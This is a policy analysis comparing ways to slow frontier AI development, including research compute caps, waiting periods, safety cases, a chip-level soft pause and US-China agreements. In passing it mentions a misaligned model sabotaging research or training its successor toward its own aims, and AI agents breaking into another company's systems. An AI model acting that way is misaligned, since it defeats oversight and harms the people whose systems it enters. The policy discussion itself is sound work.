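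The estimated delays are small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, finds that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's latest model and found that superintelligence would be delayed by 126 days with a 60-day wait and 37 days with a 14-day wait. Amodei hoped in September that pacing would gain an extra year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals so far would not.

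In the AI Futures model, better AI makes research faster, and faster research produces better AI. Part of this effect comes from "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running), which improves as AI advances. A waiting period doesn't stop this loop because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

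Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI improves fast enough to double the speed of research every 12 months. Researchers whose tools are two months out of date then work at 2^(−2/12), or 89%, of the speed they could have with current tools. If research speed instead doubles every two months, the same wait cuts their speed in half. A waiting period therefore has little effect when progress is slow and a larger one as progress speeds up, which is why the later milestone moves by more than the earlier one.

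A longer wait would do more. In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested that companies wait about nine months after a model finishes training before using it for AI research. If research speed doubles every 12 months, researchers would work at about 59% of full speed. The wait would also delay when a misaligned model could sabotage research or train the next model to serve its own aims.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions. They rest on the generous assumptions that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, but a company could say that an upgrade was too minor to count as a new model.

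The model's forecasts also depend heavily on how quickly AI develops research taste. In his variant, ronbodkin separates judging whether a small experiment's result will hold at full scale from judging whether good test scores translate into real value, which he calls validity. AI gets little clear feedback on validity, so he expects its judgement there to improve at a sixth of the rate that the AI Futures model uses. That change alone moves the forecast for automating nearly all white-collar work from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is several times the delay from any waiting period under discussion. The estimated delays are probably more reliable than the dates, because each compares two runs that share the same assumptions. But if ronbodkin is right, a waiting period would also have less effect while progress stays slow.

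Postponing a training run delays dangerous capabilities even less than a short wait does. In Lifland's model, they arrive only two to three days later if a company postpones pretraining, the long first stage of training, by six weeks while continuing its other research. Researchers keep finding better methods during those six weeks, so the postponed run produces a better model. Lifland thinks the real delay would be slightly longer. He also warns that postponing a run creates a software overhang, a stock of unused ideas that a rival could steal in the meantime.

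#### Whether Anthropic's 14 days are enough

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day commitment hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down to 85. If AI passes out of human control after six more generations of Claude, six 14-day waits buy only 84 days, even if no progress happens during them. Gould and Bostock's figure of 37 days is less than half that because, in their model, progress continues during the waits.

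Lifland is more favourable, describing the effect as non-negligible and seeing value in a company practising the technique before it has to rely on it. Both views seem right. Two weeks is too short to solve alignment, but Anthropic may learn how to separate capabilities research from its other uses of a new model, a separation that a longer wait would also require.

Häggström objects more strongly to Amodei's refusal to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally. Amodei argues for staying near the front because good practices spread by example, and a leader's example carries more weight. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Fourteen days hardly threatens Anthropic's lead, so the commitment doesn't show how much of that lead the company would give up for safety.

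#### Checking a wait and what it leaves for defenders

To enforce a wait, an inspector has to know not only the date but also which model did which job inside the company. Staff could also get around the wait by using the customer version, or by hiring an outside firm that uses it, and bringing the results back. Lifland argues that inspectors would therefore need much the same compute records as they would for a cap.

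Defenders lose little under a waiting period. As Amodei defines it, the wait applies only to using a new model for work that makes future models more capable, so safety researchers can study the model from the first day. If the company also releases the model immediately, people who patch software can use it before the company's own capabilities researchers can. But attackers can use it too, and defenders will get their next model slightly later.

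### Putting a cap and a wait into law

A cap on AI R&D compute works immediately, whereas a deployment lag matters most once AI does much of the research. The LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) rates the two as about equally good and favors combining them if possible. If one were much easier to pass, it would be better to push for that one.

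In California, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December. It would impose both the cap and the wait from 1 April 2027, but doesn't yet specify the size of the cap or the length of the wait. The bill would apply to developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year and have trained a model using more than 10^25 operations. During the wait, a developer could still train and test a model, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think the bill might buy a year or so, an estimate they call quite optimistic. They support the bill and have advised one of the groups behind it.

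They also point out that both limits cover only models above 10^25 operations. This is a serious loophole because training methods improve so quickly that a new model just under the threshold can beat a larger one from several months earlier. A company could do its AI research with small new models, and the wait would hardly slow it. It might also outsource research to start-ups, which the bill doesn't limit, or choose whichever way of counting operations makes its research share look smallest.

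The bill also wouldn't require independent verification of the compute reports until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins, and the regulator couldn't audit companies itself in the meantime. The analysis's authors all expect, in their median forecasts, that AI will fully automate AI research during 2027. If they are right, verification would start only after the automation that the law is supposed to slow. Their first recommendation is to remove or revise the exemption for smaller models.

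### Blocking a model until someone shows that it is safe

A safety case is an argument, supported by evidence, that a model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. Under safety-case-based pacing, a company must make this argument before it deploys a model. If outside auditors aren't convinced, the company must stop development until it addresses their concerns. Amodei supports a similar system in which the government could block both the release and the internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

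This approach delays companies only when there is a reason to. A company with a good safety case could go ahead at once, whereas a cap slows harmless models as much as dangerous ones. In August, Lifland and colleagues described a system in which assessors hold each company below a fixed level of risk, such as a 1% chance per month of an existential catastrophe. Another advantage, they argued, is that companies might agree to use algorithms that were ten times less efficient but safer, because these would lower everyone's measured risk. They thought this would be the ideal system if governments could run it well.

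By November the same organisation was arguing against starting with safety-case-based pacing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Some dangers also don't come from deployment. For example, thieves could steal a company's research ideas and misuse them even if the company never built a dangerous model.

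Westover's other main objection, a more fundamental one, is that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements that other experts could reasonably dispute, while companies and investors pressed them to approve models. He expects the auditors to give in, and dangerous development would then continue with official approval.

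One could reply that if nobody can make a convincing safety case, auditors who follow the rule should refuse every dangerous model, which would mean a long pause. Westover's prediction is about people under pressure, and it might not hold with independent auditors and a legal presumption against approval. But a court or regulator would still need a written standard for a good safety case, and he thinks one would be very hard to draft.

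Nobody can give a useful estimate of the delay, because it could be nothing if auditors approve every model or many years if they approve none. The delay also depends on what the company must stop doing. If it loses only the right to release a model, its own researchers can keep using the model to build a better one. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, prefers blocking the internal use of risky models to moving compute away from research. That would at least keep risky models from being used to build better ones, though a software overhang would still build up if researchers continued with older models.

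Strict safety-case-based pacing comes closest to the late freeze in the earlier illustration. It gives defenders the same large gain, and it also depends on recognising a dangerous model in time.

On the day Amodei announced the 14-day wait, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a different kind of threshold, with evolving limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned. Reece says Amodei worries more about how fast AI advances, while Altman and Brockman worry more about how far ahead of people it gets. Such a limit would need an agreed measure of intelligence. It would also do little until AI got close to it, so it belongs with the conditional plans.

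### Switching off most of the world's AI chips

Buterin proposes the boldest measure, a "soft pause" button for the world, although he had been uneasy about slowing anything. Critics told him that defensive technology was a fine plan for the next 50 years but that superintelligence might be only six years away. He answered in January 2025 with the post "d/acc: one year later", republished as *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025). In it, he says he would first try making people legally liable for harm that AI causes, and would want the button if that wasn't enough.

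The button would cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one to two years at a critical moment. Makers of industrial AI hardware would build in a trusted chip that lets the machine run only if it receives a signature every week from each of three major international institutions, at least one of which has no military ties. Consumer devices such as laptops would be exempt, and Buterin thinks the nuisance of weekly signatures would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

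The signatures would not name particular machines, so the institutions could only authorise all of them or none. Buterin wants this because he thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and ordinary safety laws usually exempt them. This design would prevent anyone from quietly keeping a military data centre running. He also prefers a limit on everyone to an export control, which restricts only the other side.

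Limits on hardware also keep working when training techniques change. Buterin became less supportive of a rule based on training costs as cheap models appeared, such as DeepSeek's V3, which cost about $6 million to train. A chip that is switched off can't run any algorithm, however efficient. But he thinks a hardware pause would also be temporary, because what takes a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later.

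The one to two years are a design choice, not a model's estimate. The actual delay would depend on how many machines contain the lock. Hardware sold before the scheme began would keep running until its owners replaced it or governments collected it, so the button would need years of preparation. Engineers would also have to make a lock that a state couldn't remove from chips in its physical possession. Once most machines had the lock, inspectors could rely on random checks, without having to read anyone's research or decide what counts as safety work.

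Each institution would also have a veto over nearly all the world's AI. A hacked signing key wouldn't be enough to keep the machines running, because the other two institutions could still refuse to sign. But an attack that prevented one institution from signing could shut the machines down within a week. Buterin says having the button does developers little harm until somebody presses it, but this is true only if developers trust all three institutions not to press it by accident or for political reasons.

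Of these options, the soft pause most hurts defenders who rely on AI. Because it is all-or-nothing to prevent exemptions for generals, hospitals and alignment researchers can't get exemptions either. A team looking for software flaws would lose its data centre and have to use whatever ran on exempt machines. Buterin argues that a year of working as if at war can equal a hundred years of complacent work. That might be roughly true of installing air filters or agreeing on a treaty, but it's much less plausible for alignment research, which needs models to study. The soft pause makes most sense as an emergency measure, for when an AI close to superintelligence has already begun to do dangerous things.

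### Comparing the options

The delays in the table run to different milestones and assume different starting dates, so they can't simply be added together or ranked.

| Instrument | Estimated delay | Ease of checking | Effect on defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on research compute from January 2027 | About a year to an intelligence explosion | Hard; auditors need complete compute records and must classify research | More compute for customers and safety, but less for safety work that also improves capabilities |
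| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Hard; inspectors must trace which model did which job | Can use new models at once if the company releases them, as can attackers |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones | As hard as for the longer wait | Almost none |
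| Six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities | Easier, if inspectors know where all the chips are | Almost none |
| Safety case before deployment | Unknown; anything from nothing to many years | Hard; depends on the auditors' judgement | Get safe models at full speed, but lose access to blocked ones |
| Soft pause through chip authorisation | 1 to 2 years by design | Fairly easy once most machines have the lock; useless for those without it | Lose most of their own AI, but gain time for work that doesn't need it |

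## Whether a slowdown can hold against rivals

A research cap or a waiting period slows only the developers that accept it. A developer that slows down while rivals carry on may lose customers, investors and any say in how the world uses AI, and a rival may build the same dangerous model a few months later anyway. How likely these outcomes are depends mostly on how far ahead the developer is and how much its rivals fear an accident.

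### The race as a game

Suppose, in an example with invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. Advanced AI is worth 100 points if it goes well and nothing if it ends in disaster. Two equally matched developers who make the same choice split the points equally, but if only one races, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. The chance of disaster is 10% if both slow down and 40% if anyone races. A's average result is its share multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, so A gets 50 × 0.9 = 45 points if both slow down and 50 × 0.6 = 30 if both race. The table gives A's points in this case and in two variations.

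| A's choice | B's choice | Equal rivals, 40% danger | Equal rivals, 50% danger | A far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 45 | 45 | 72 |
| Race | Slow | 48 | 40 | 54 |
| Slow | Race | 12 | 10 | 56 |
| Race | Race | 30 | 25 | 48 |

When the rivals are equal and the danger is 40%, A does better by racing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 30 points each, although they could have had 45 each if both had slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If A slows down alone, the danger stays at 40% and B takes the lead, leaving A with a smaller share.

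If racing carries a 50% danger, A would rather slow down as long as B does too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and developers can avoid racing if they trust each other enough. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it is more than 75% sure that B will. Two developers who both want a slowdown may therefore still race, because neither can see what the other is doing.

In the last column, A starts far ahead. Its share is 80 if both make the same choice, 90 if it races alone and 70 if it slows alone. B is so far from a dangerous model that the danger is only 20% when B races alone, but it is 40% whenever A races. A now does better by slowing down, regardless of what B does.

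People who disagree about slowing down often disagree about how large the danger is or how close the race is. Someone who thinks the danger is small, or that the leaders are closely matched, will expect any slowdown to collapse, while someone who thinks the danger is large will look for ways to build trust.

### One company stopping alone

Critics of a pause by one company say laggards would catch up. Anthropic warned in June that slowing alone could reduce overall safety if less cautious developers kept advancing, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development if society struggles* (2026). The blogger Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) makes the same case at length. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that responsible companies must stop, and their employees resign, whatever their rivals do.

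Alexander reasons that a company six months ahead of its rivals can spend six months on alignment before anyone else catches up. He thinks it should use that time at the very end, when it can study models on the brink of superintelligence. If it stops today, it uses up its lead studying weaker models. His backup plan if there is no global pause, which he calls Plan C, is for the companies that take alignment seriously to stop together at the last moment. Like the late freeze in the earlier illustration, this depends on somebody recognising that moment.

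In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) replies that Alexander is attacking a pause with no plan for what happens if nobody follows. In Irving's version, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It defines the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offers to adapt the definition over time so that others can join. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work instead of dismissing them. If others don't follow, the company resumes training.

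The objection that rivals will catch up is much weaker against this plan, because the company can limit how much of its lead it risks. If it is six months ahead and stops for two, it is still about four months ahead when it resumes. Setbacks of roughly this size already happen. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Avi Parrack, 2026) cites failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

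The value of a pause to the company depends on its rivals' incentives. If they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by continuing whatever the others do, they will carry on and the company will have lost two months. If they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause as long as the others do, a real pause may persuade them where another public statement would not, because they can see the company giving up time.

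The hard part is deciding whether rivals have followed. A rival might cancel its largest training run but continue its small experiments, or promise to stop after one more release. Alexander thinks companies would promise a conditional pause more readily than an unconditional one. Irving disagrees, because a conditional promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about its competitors, which companies rarely do. His own plan has the same problem, since a company needs that evidence to decide when to resume. A fixed date would help. For example, the company could resume after 60 days unless certain named rivals had stopped and let outside evaluators confirm it.

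### The companies of one country

Companies could escape the prisoner's dilemma by agreeing to slow down together, but in the United States such an agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they offer customers, even when each could legally do so alone.

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of themselves and other subscribers. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which makes a subscription worth less. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that their main evidence comes from 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with it. The plaintiffs trace the alleged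 coordination to the employees' letter in July. They will have to persuade a court that public statements of support amount to an agreement.

The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies decide how safe it is. So even if the plaintiffs win, a company could still try Irving's conditional pause, and legislators could impose a research cap or a waiting period.

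Amodei had anticipated the legal problem. He wrote that it would help if the government mediated talks between the companies, or at least enabled them. To enable the talks, officials would have to issue a narrow antitrust waiver, but they wouldn't have to take part. Altman said safety work doesn't need to wait for a waiver. That is probably true of some safety work, such as sharing a test for dangerous behaviour, but an agreement to develop models more slowly is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

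A waiver would only permit an agreement, so a company that stayed out could use the time to catch up, whereas a law can bind every company. In the 40% column, A gains 3 points by racing if B slows down and 18 points by racing if B races. A penalty worth more than 18 points would make slowing down A's better choice whatever B does. But A will consider its chance of being caught. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be worth more than 36 points. Reliable records of how companies use their compute would make violations easier to catch, which would allow smaller penalties.

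The Trump administration has not offered to help companies slow down. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarises its terms for the industry leaders it gathered at the White House on 29 September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The administration is more open to outside inspection. Amodei says the White House Accord on Super Intelligence recommends industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Those evaluators could later check whether companies were obeying a speed limit if Congress or the states imposed one.

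### Whether the United States can slow down without China

Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is an imaginary dialogue in which a supporter proposes that the US and China both pause, and the opponent keeps replying that China will win if America pauses alone. Whether America can slow down alone without losing to China is a separate question from whether the two countries could agree to slow down together, but people often answer one with arguments about the other.

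Parrack gives the most detailed argument that America can slow down alone without too much risk to its national security. Writing for Forethought, a research organisation, he takes the safety case for pacing as given and considers only national security. He thinks America's real advantage over China is its lead of several years in compute, not its models' lead of a few months.

He estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra compute allows more experiments and more AI researchers, but running them all in parallel is inefficient, so he thinks 3.5 times the compute makes research only about 1.9 times as fast. An American company could therefore match a Chinese company's research with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

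Parrack adds that even if both countries' models were equally good, America could run about nine times as many of them. If China used half its compute for research and American companies together matched that amount, America would have 17 times as much compute left for running AI as China (8.5 units to 0.5, counting China's total as one unit). Parrack would use some of that compute to run several AI defenders for every AI attacker.

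#### How long a six-month lead would last

Parrack's ratio of nine to one is uncertain, but two other estimates also show a large American lead in compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that America had 77% of total compute and China 12%, a ratio of a little over six to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* put the ratio at about ten to one.

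A more basic objection is that national chip totals may not matter much. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match the Americans. It suggests that China could do this for training runs on about 100,000 chips, and possibly on several hundred thousand. But it projects that a single frontier model will need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, which would make China's smaller total matter more.

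By one measure, Chinese models are about six months behind US models. In a reply on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026), a LessWrong user compared scores on an index of model capabilities from the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October, scored 162. The first model to beat that score was OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, on 23 April. Abu Baker concludes that the US could slow down for a month or so without risking its lead, and that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to coordinate.

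These figures allow a rough check on the research cap described earlier. The check uses Parrack's conversion from compute to research speed, in which speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, but the calculation isn't his. It assumes the Chinese laboratory uses 66% of its compute for capabilities research, the share in Larsen and Dean's example of a company before a slowdown. The last column assumes China puts all its compute into one laboratory while America splits its compute evenly among four companies, so each American company has 9 ÷ 4 = 2.25 times as much as the Chinese laboratory.

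| Share of the US company's compute spent on capabilities research | How long a 6-month lead lasts if the US company has 3.5 times the compute | How long it lasts if China pools its compute |
|---|---|---|
| 66% (no cap) | Lead grows | Lead grows |
| 20% | Lead grows slightly | About 34 months |
| 15% | About 54 months | About 21 months |
| None (pause) | 6 months | 6 months |

For example, an American company under a 15% cap would use 0.15 × 3.5 = 0.525 units for research, compared with the Chinese laboratory's 0.66. It would progress at about 89% of the Chinese laboratory's speed and lose 0.11 months of its lead each month, so a six-month lead would last about 54 months. On these assumptions, America would keep most of its lead through a year under a 15% cap, even if China pools everything, but would lose it during a year's pause. The calculation leaves out growth in compute and assumes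 that each laboratory has to make its own progress.

#### Copying and theft

That last assumption is the weakest, as Parrack admits. Chinese developers can distil an American model by training their own model on its answers. They might also steal the model itself or the research ideas behind it. Parrack calls America's lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can take much of it overnight. He thinks the leading companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state, and cites a 2024 RAND report in support.

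He counts this as a reason for pacing, since companies would have more time to improve security. But companies would still sell access to their models under his version of pacing, and a research cap would shift even more compute to customers. Distillers would then have more to copy unless companies got better at detecting them.

Copying could also help a slowdown hold. A developer who learns from the leader's models can catch up quickly but has nothing left to copy once it draws level, so Chinese progress that depended on American models would slow when American progress did. Changes in the American lead should show whether it does depend on them, though one comparison of two models isn't enough to tell. If American companies really do research 1.9 times as fast, the lead should widen. If it stays near six months, Chinese laboratories are probably getting a good deal of their progress from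 American models or published research.

Stealing a model also doesn't give the thief the chips to run it. If China stole America's best model tomorrow, the two countries would have equally good AI, but Parrack estimates that America could still run nine times as much of it and do research faster.

#### Export controls on chips

Parrack's argument therefore depends on America keeping its lead in compute, which depends partly on export controls. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that after the November summit in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. Chinese companies were ordering few H200s as the country tried to build its own chips, though Bessent thought China was probably many years behind.

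Chip manufacturing is difficult to copy. The leading manufacturer, Taiwan's TSMC, relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has managed to make. According to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC produces fewer usable chips, and they perform worse. The project expects China to keep relying partly on smuggling, so the outcome depends on how well America enforces its rules. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) expected the capability gap to widen as controls took effect.

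Chinese companies have also been able to rent advanced chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department moved to restrict this in November. Counting only the chips inside China would understate what Chinese companies could use before the new rule. The rule could widen America's lead if officials can enforce it abroad.

Anthropic wants America to tighten these controls and disrupt distillation. It argues that a secure American lead would make it easier to engage China on safety. Anthropic would benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors, which is a reason to treat its advice with some caution. But the argument has some merit, because a country losing a close race has little reason to slow down.

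Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the zero-sum thinking behind them, in which whichever country builds human-level AI first wins. Chips and export controls were still in dispute after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The controls may therefore give China a reason to refuse to join a slowdown, even though they give America time for one.

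### Designs for an agreement with China

Even if Parrack is right, a unilateral slowdown gains only limited time. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead is far too short for that. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough. On Lifland's view, a long enough slowdown requires an agreement with China, and he names two designs for one, Plan A and Plan S.

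Plan A is the AI Futures Project's July plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group describes it in a scenario, "AI 2040", which it presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted. The two governments hold back better algorithms, so AI improves mostly because the world builds more chips. The plan also requires AI research ideas to be public.

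One reader objects that public research could lead to an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which limits on giant data centres wouldn't cover. This reader would stop researchers from sharing new discoveries and place Chinese officials in American laboratories and vice versa. One of the plan's authors replies that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, though he would consider them with enough political support.

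Another commenter objects to the secret version. If both governments learned of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could run it in a hidden facility. The agreement would then survive only if each government feared superintelligence too much to run one even when it could cheat undetected. That would take much more fear than signing the agreement.

Plan A lets the supply of chips grow, which is risky because more chips would make any sudden improvement in algorithms more powerful. One commenter prefers a variant called Plan A*, which severely limits chips and so slows algorithmic progress, and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Plan A* would also be easier to verify, since inspectors can count chips more easily than they can track new ideas for algorithms.

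Plan S is a stricter proposal, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A coalition led by America and China would halt dangerous advances in AI while people kept using current, safe applications. It would limit the scale of training and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. It would also prohibit research that makes cheating on the agreement easier to hide, which could include ways to spread training over many small sites.

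Plan S has no fixed end date. The halt would last until AI development could go ahead without catastrophic risk, and some of its supporters hope it would last more than 25 years. That is far longer than Carlsmith expects any restraint on AI to hold. Because the parties lack trust in each other, Scher and colleagues make verification central to the agreement. It would enforce the training limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners use them, and would counter forbidden research with legal prohibitions and several kinds of verification.

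Both plans make a more believable case for limiting chips than for limiting research. Large data centres need a lot of equipment and electricity, which other countries can look for, but a small team can test ideas with much less. A commenter on Plan A estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, chip limits would also hold back most research, and an agreement could survive some secret work. But if small teams can find a much more efficient method, inspectors would need access to people and laboratories as well as chips, which neither government is likely to welcome.

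The assurance game gives a rough idea of how good the checks must be. If the danger is 50%, each side has to be more than 75% sure that the other is complying. To provide that assurance, inspectors have to catch a large secret project before it gets far ahead, but they can miss some small violations.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose doesn't exist yet. The US and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. After Trump hosted Xi at the White House in September, his administration announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War's red telephone. It wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S.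 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing did not immediately comment on the White House's statements, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent expects the dialogue to include exchanging good practices for testing advanced models before release. Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He said competition between the countries would not affect this.

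None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or lets either inspect the other. But if a swarm of American agents broke into Chinese computers, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American officials could use the channel to explain that it was an accident before Beijing treated it as an attack. Shared testing methods would also give the countries a common way to describe dangerous models, which negotiators would need for a stronger agreement.

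Xi has been more willing than Trump to publicly support coordination on AI safety. He said in September that AI must develop under human control. In Shenzhen he urged the United States and China to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi's statements are weak evidence of what China would accept, since they commit it to nothing and a country that is behind gains from any rule that slows the leader. But they make it harder to argue that America can't slow down because China would never discuss it.

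Lifland would test China's intentions by pausing American AI research as soon as possible and then negotiating Plan A or Plan S. The pause would buy time and show that America is serious. If negotiations failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, and he would combine talks with continued export controls.

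Lifland's plan applies Irving's conditional pause to a whole country. The practical problem is that a complete pause uses up a six-month lead in six months, and governments may well need longer than that to negotiate inspections of each other's data centres. A 15% research cap during the talks would send a weaker signal, but by the rough calculation above it would give negotiators 21 to 54 months.

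## Building defences in the time gained

Defenders could work during the same months as negotiators. How much they would get done in a year or two depends largely on how many people have to act. A browser maker can repair its own code in weeks, but replacing old encryption takes work by nearly every organisation that uses computers.

### How long defenders have to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, explains that defenders face a deadline because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly, even as the best models get more expensive to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that wants to keep a given capability, such as help with attacking a power grid, from terrorists therefore has to watch more people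 every year. Toner compares this to nuclear controls in a world where bombs needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

Toner concludes that dangerous capabilities will spread, and that society should prepare during the adaptation buffer, before they do. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back open versions of new models. Forecasters can make it start earlier, because defenders can begin work as soon as they clearly see a capability coming. When Toner wrote, OpenAI had already reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, so she thought defenders should start preparing for that capability immediately.

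Slowing the frontier doesn't automatically lengthen the buffer. Suppose a leading company would build a dangerous model in month 12 and open-weight developers would match it in month 24, a buffer of 12 months. If the leader slows down and builds it in month 18 while the others keep to their schedule, the buffer shrinks to six months. If the others rely on copying the leader, they slip to month 30, so the buffer is still 12 months but everyone has six more months of warning. Pacing therefore helps against misuse only if the followers slow down too, either because the rules bind them or because they have nothing to copy.

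Preparation can include more than better software. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. It distinguishes measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. To protect a hospital's computers, for example, police could deter attackers, the hospital could install security patches, and its staff could practise restoring records from backups. Backups work even against attacks that nobody foresaw.

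### Giving defenders a strong model first

Project Glasswing is the largest test so far of deliberately using a buffer. Anthropic (2026) launched it on 7 April with eleven other organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By then, Mythos Preview had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic kept the model from the public and let its partners use it to search their own code for flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

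Companies that owned their code made quick progress. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious.

It is less clear how much of this required Mythos. An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also found that the model could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable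 test networks on its own.

Epoch AI had no good benchmark for how well models find flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing also brought a surge of spending, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased.

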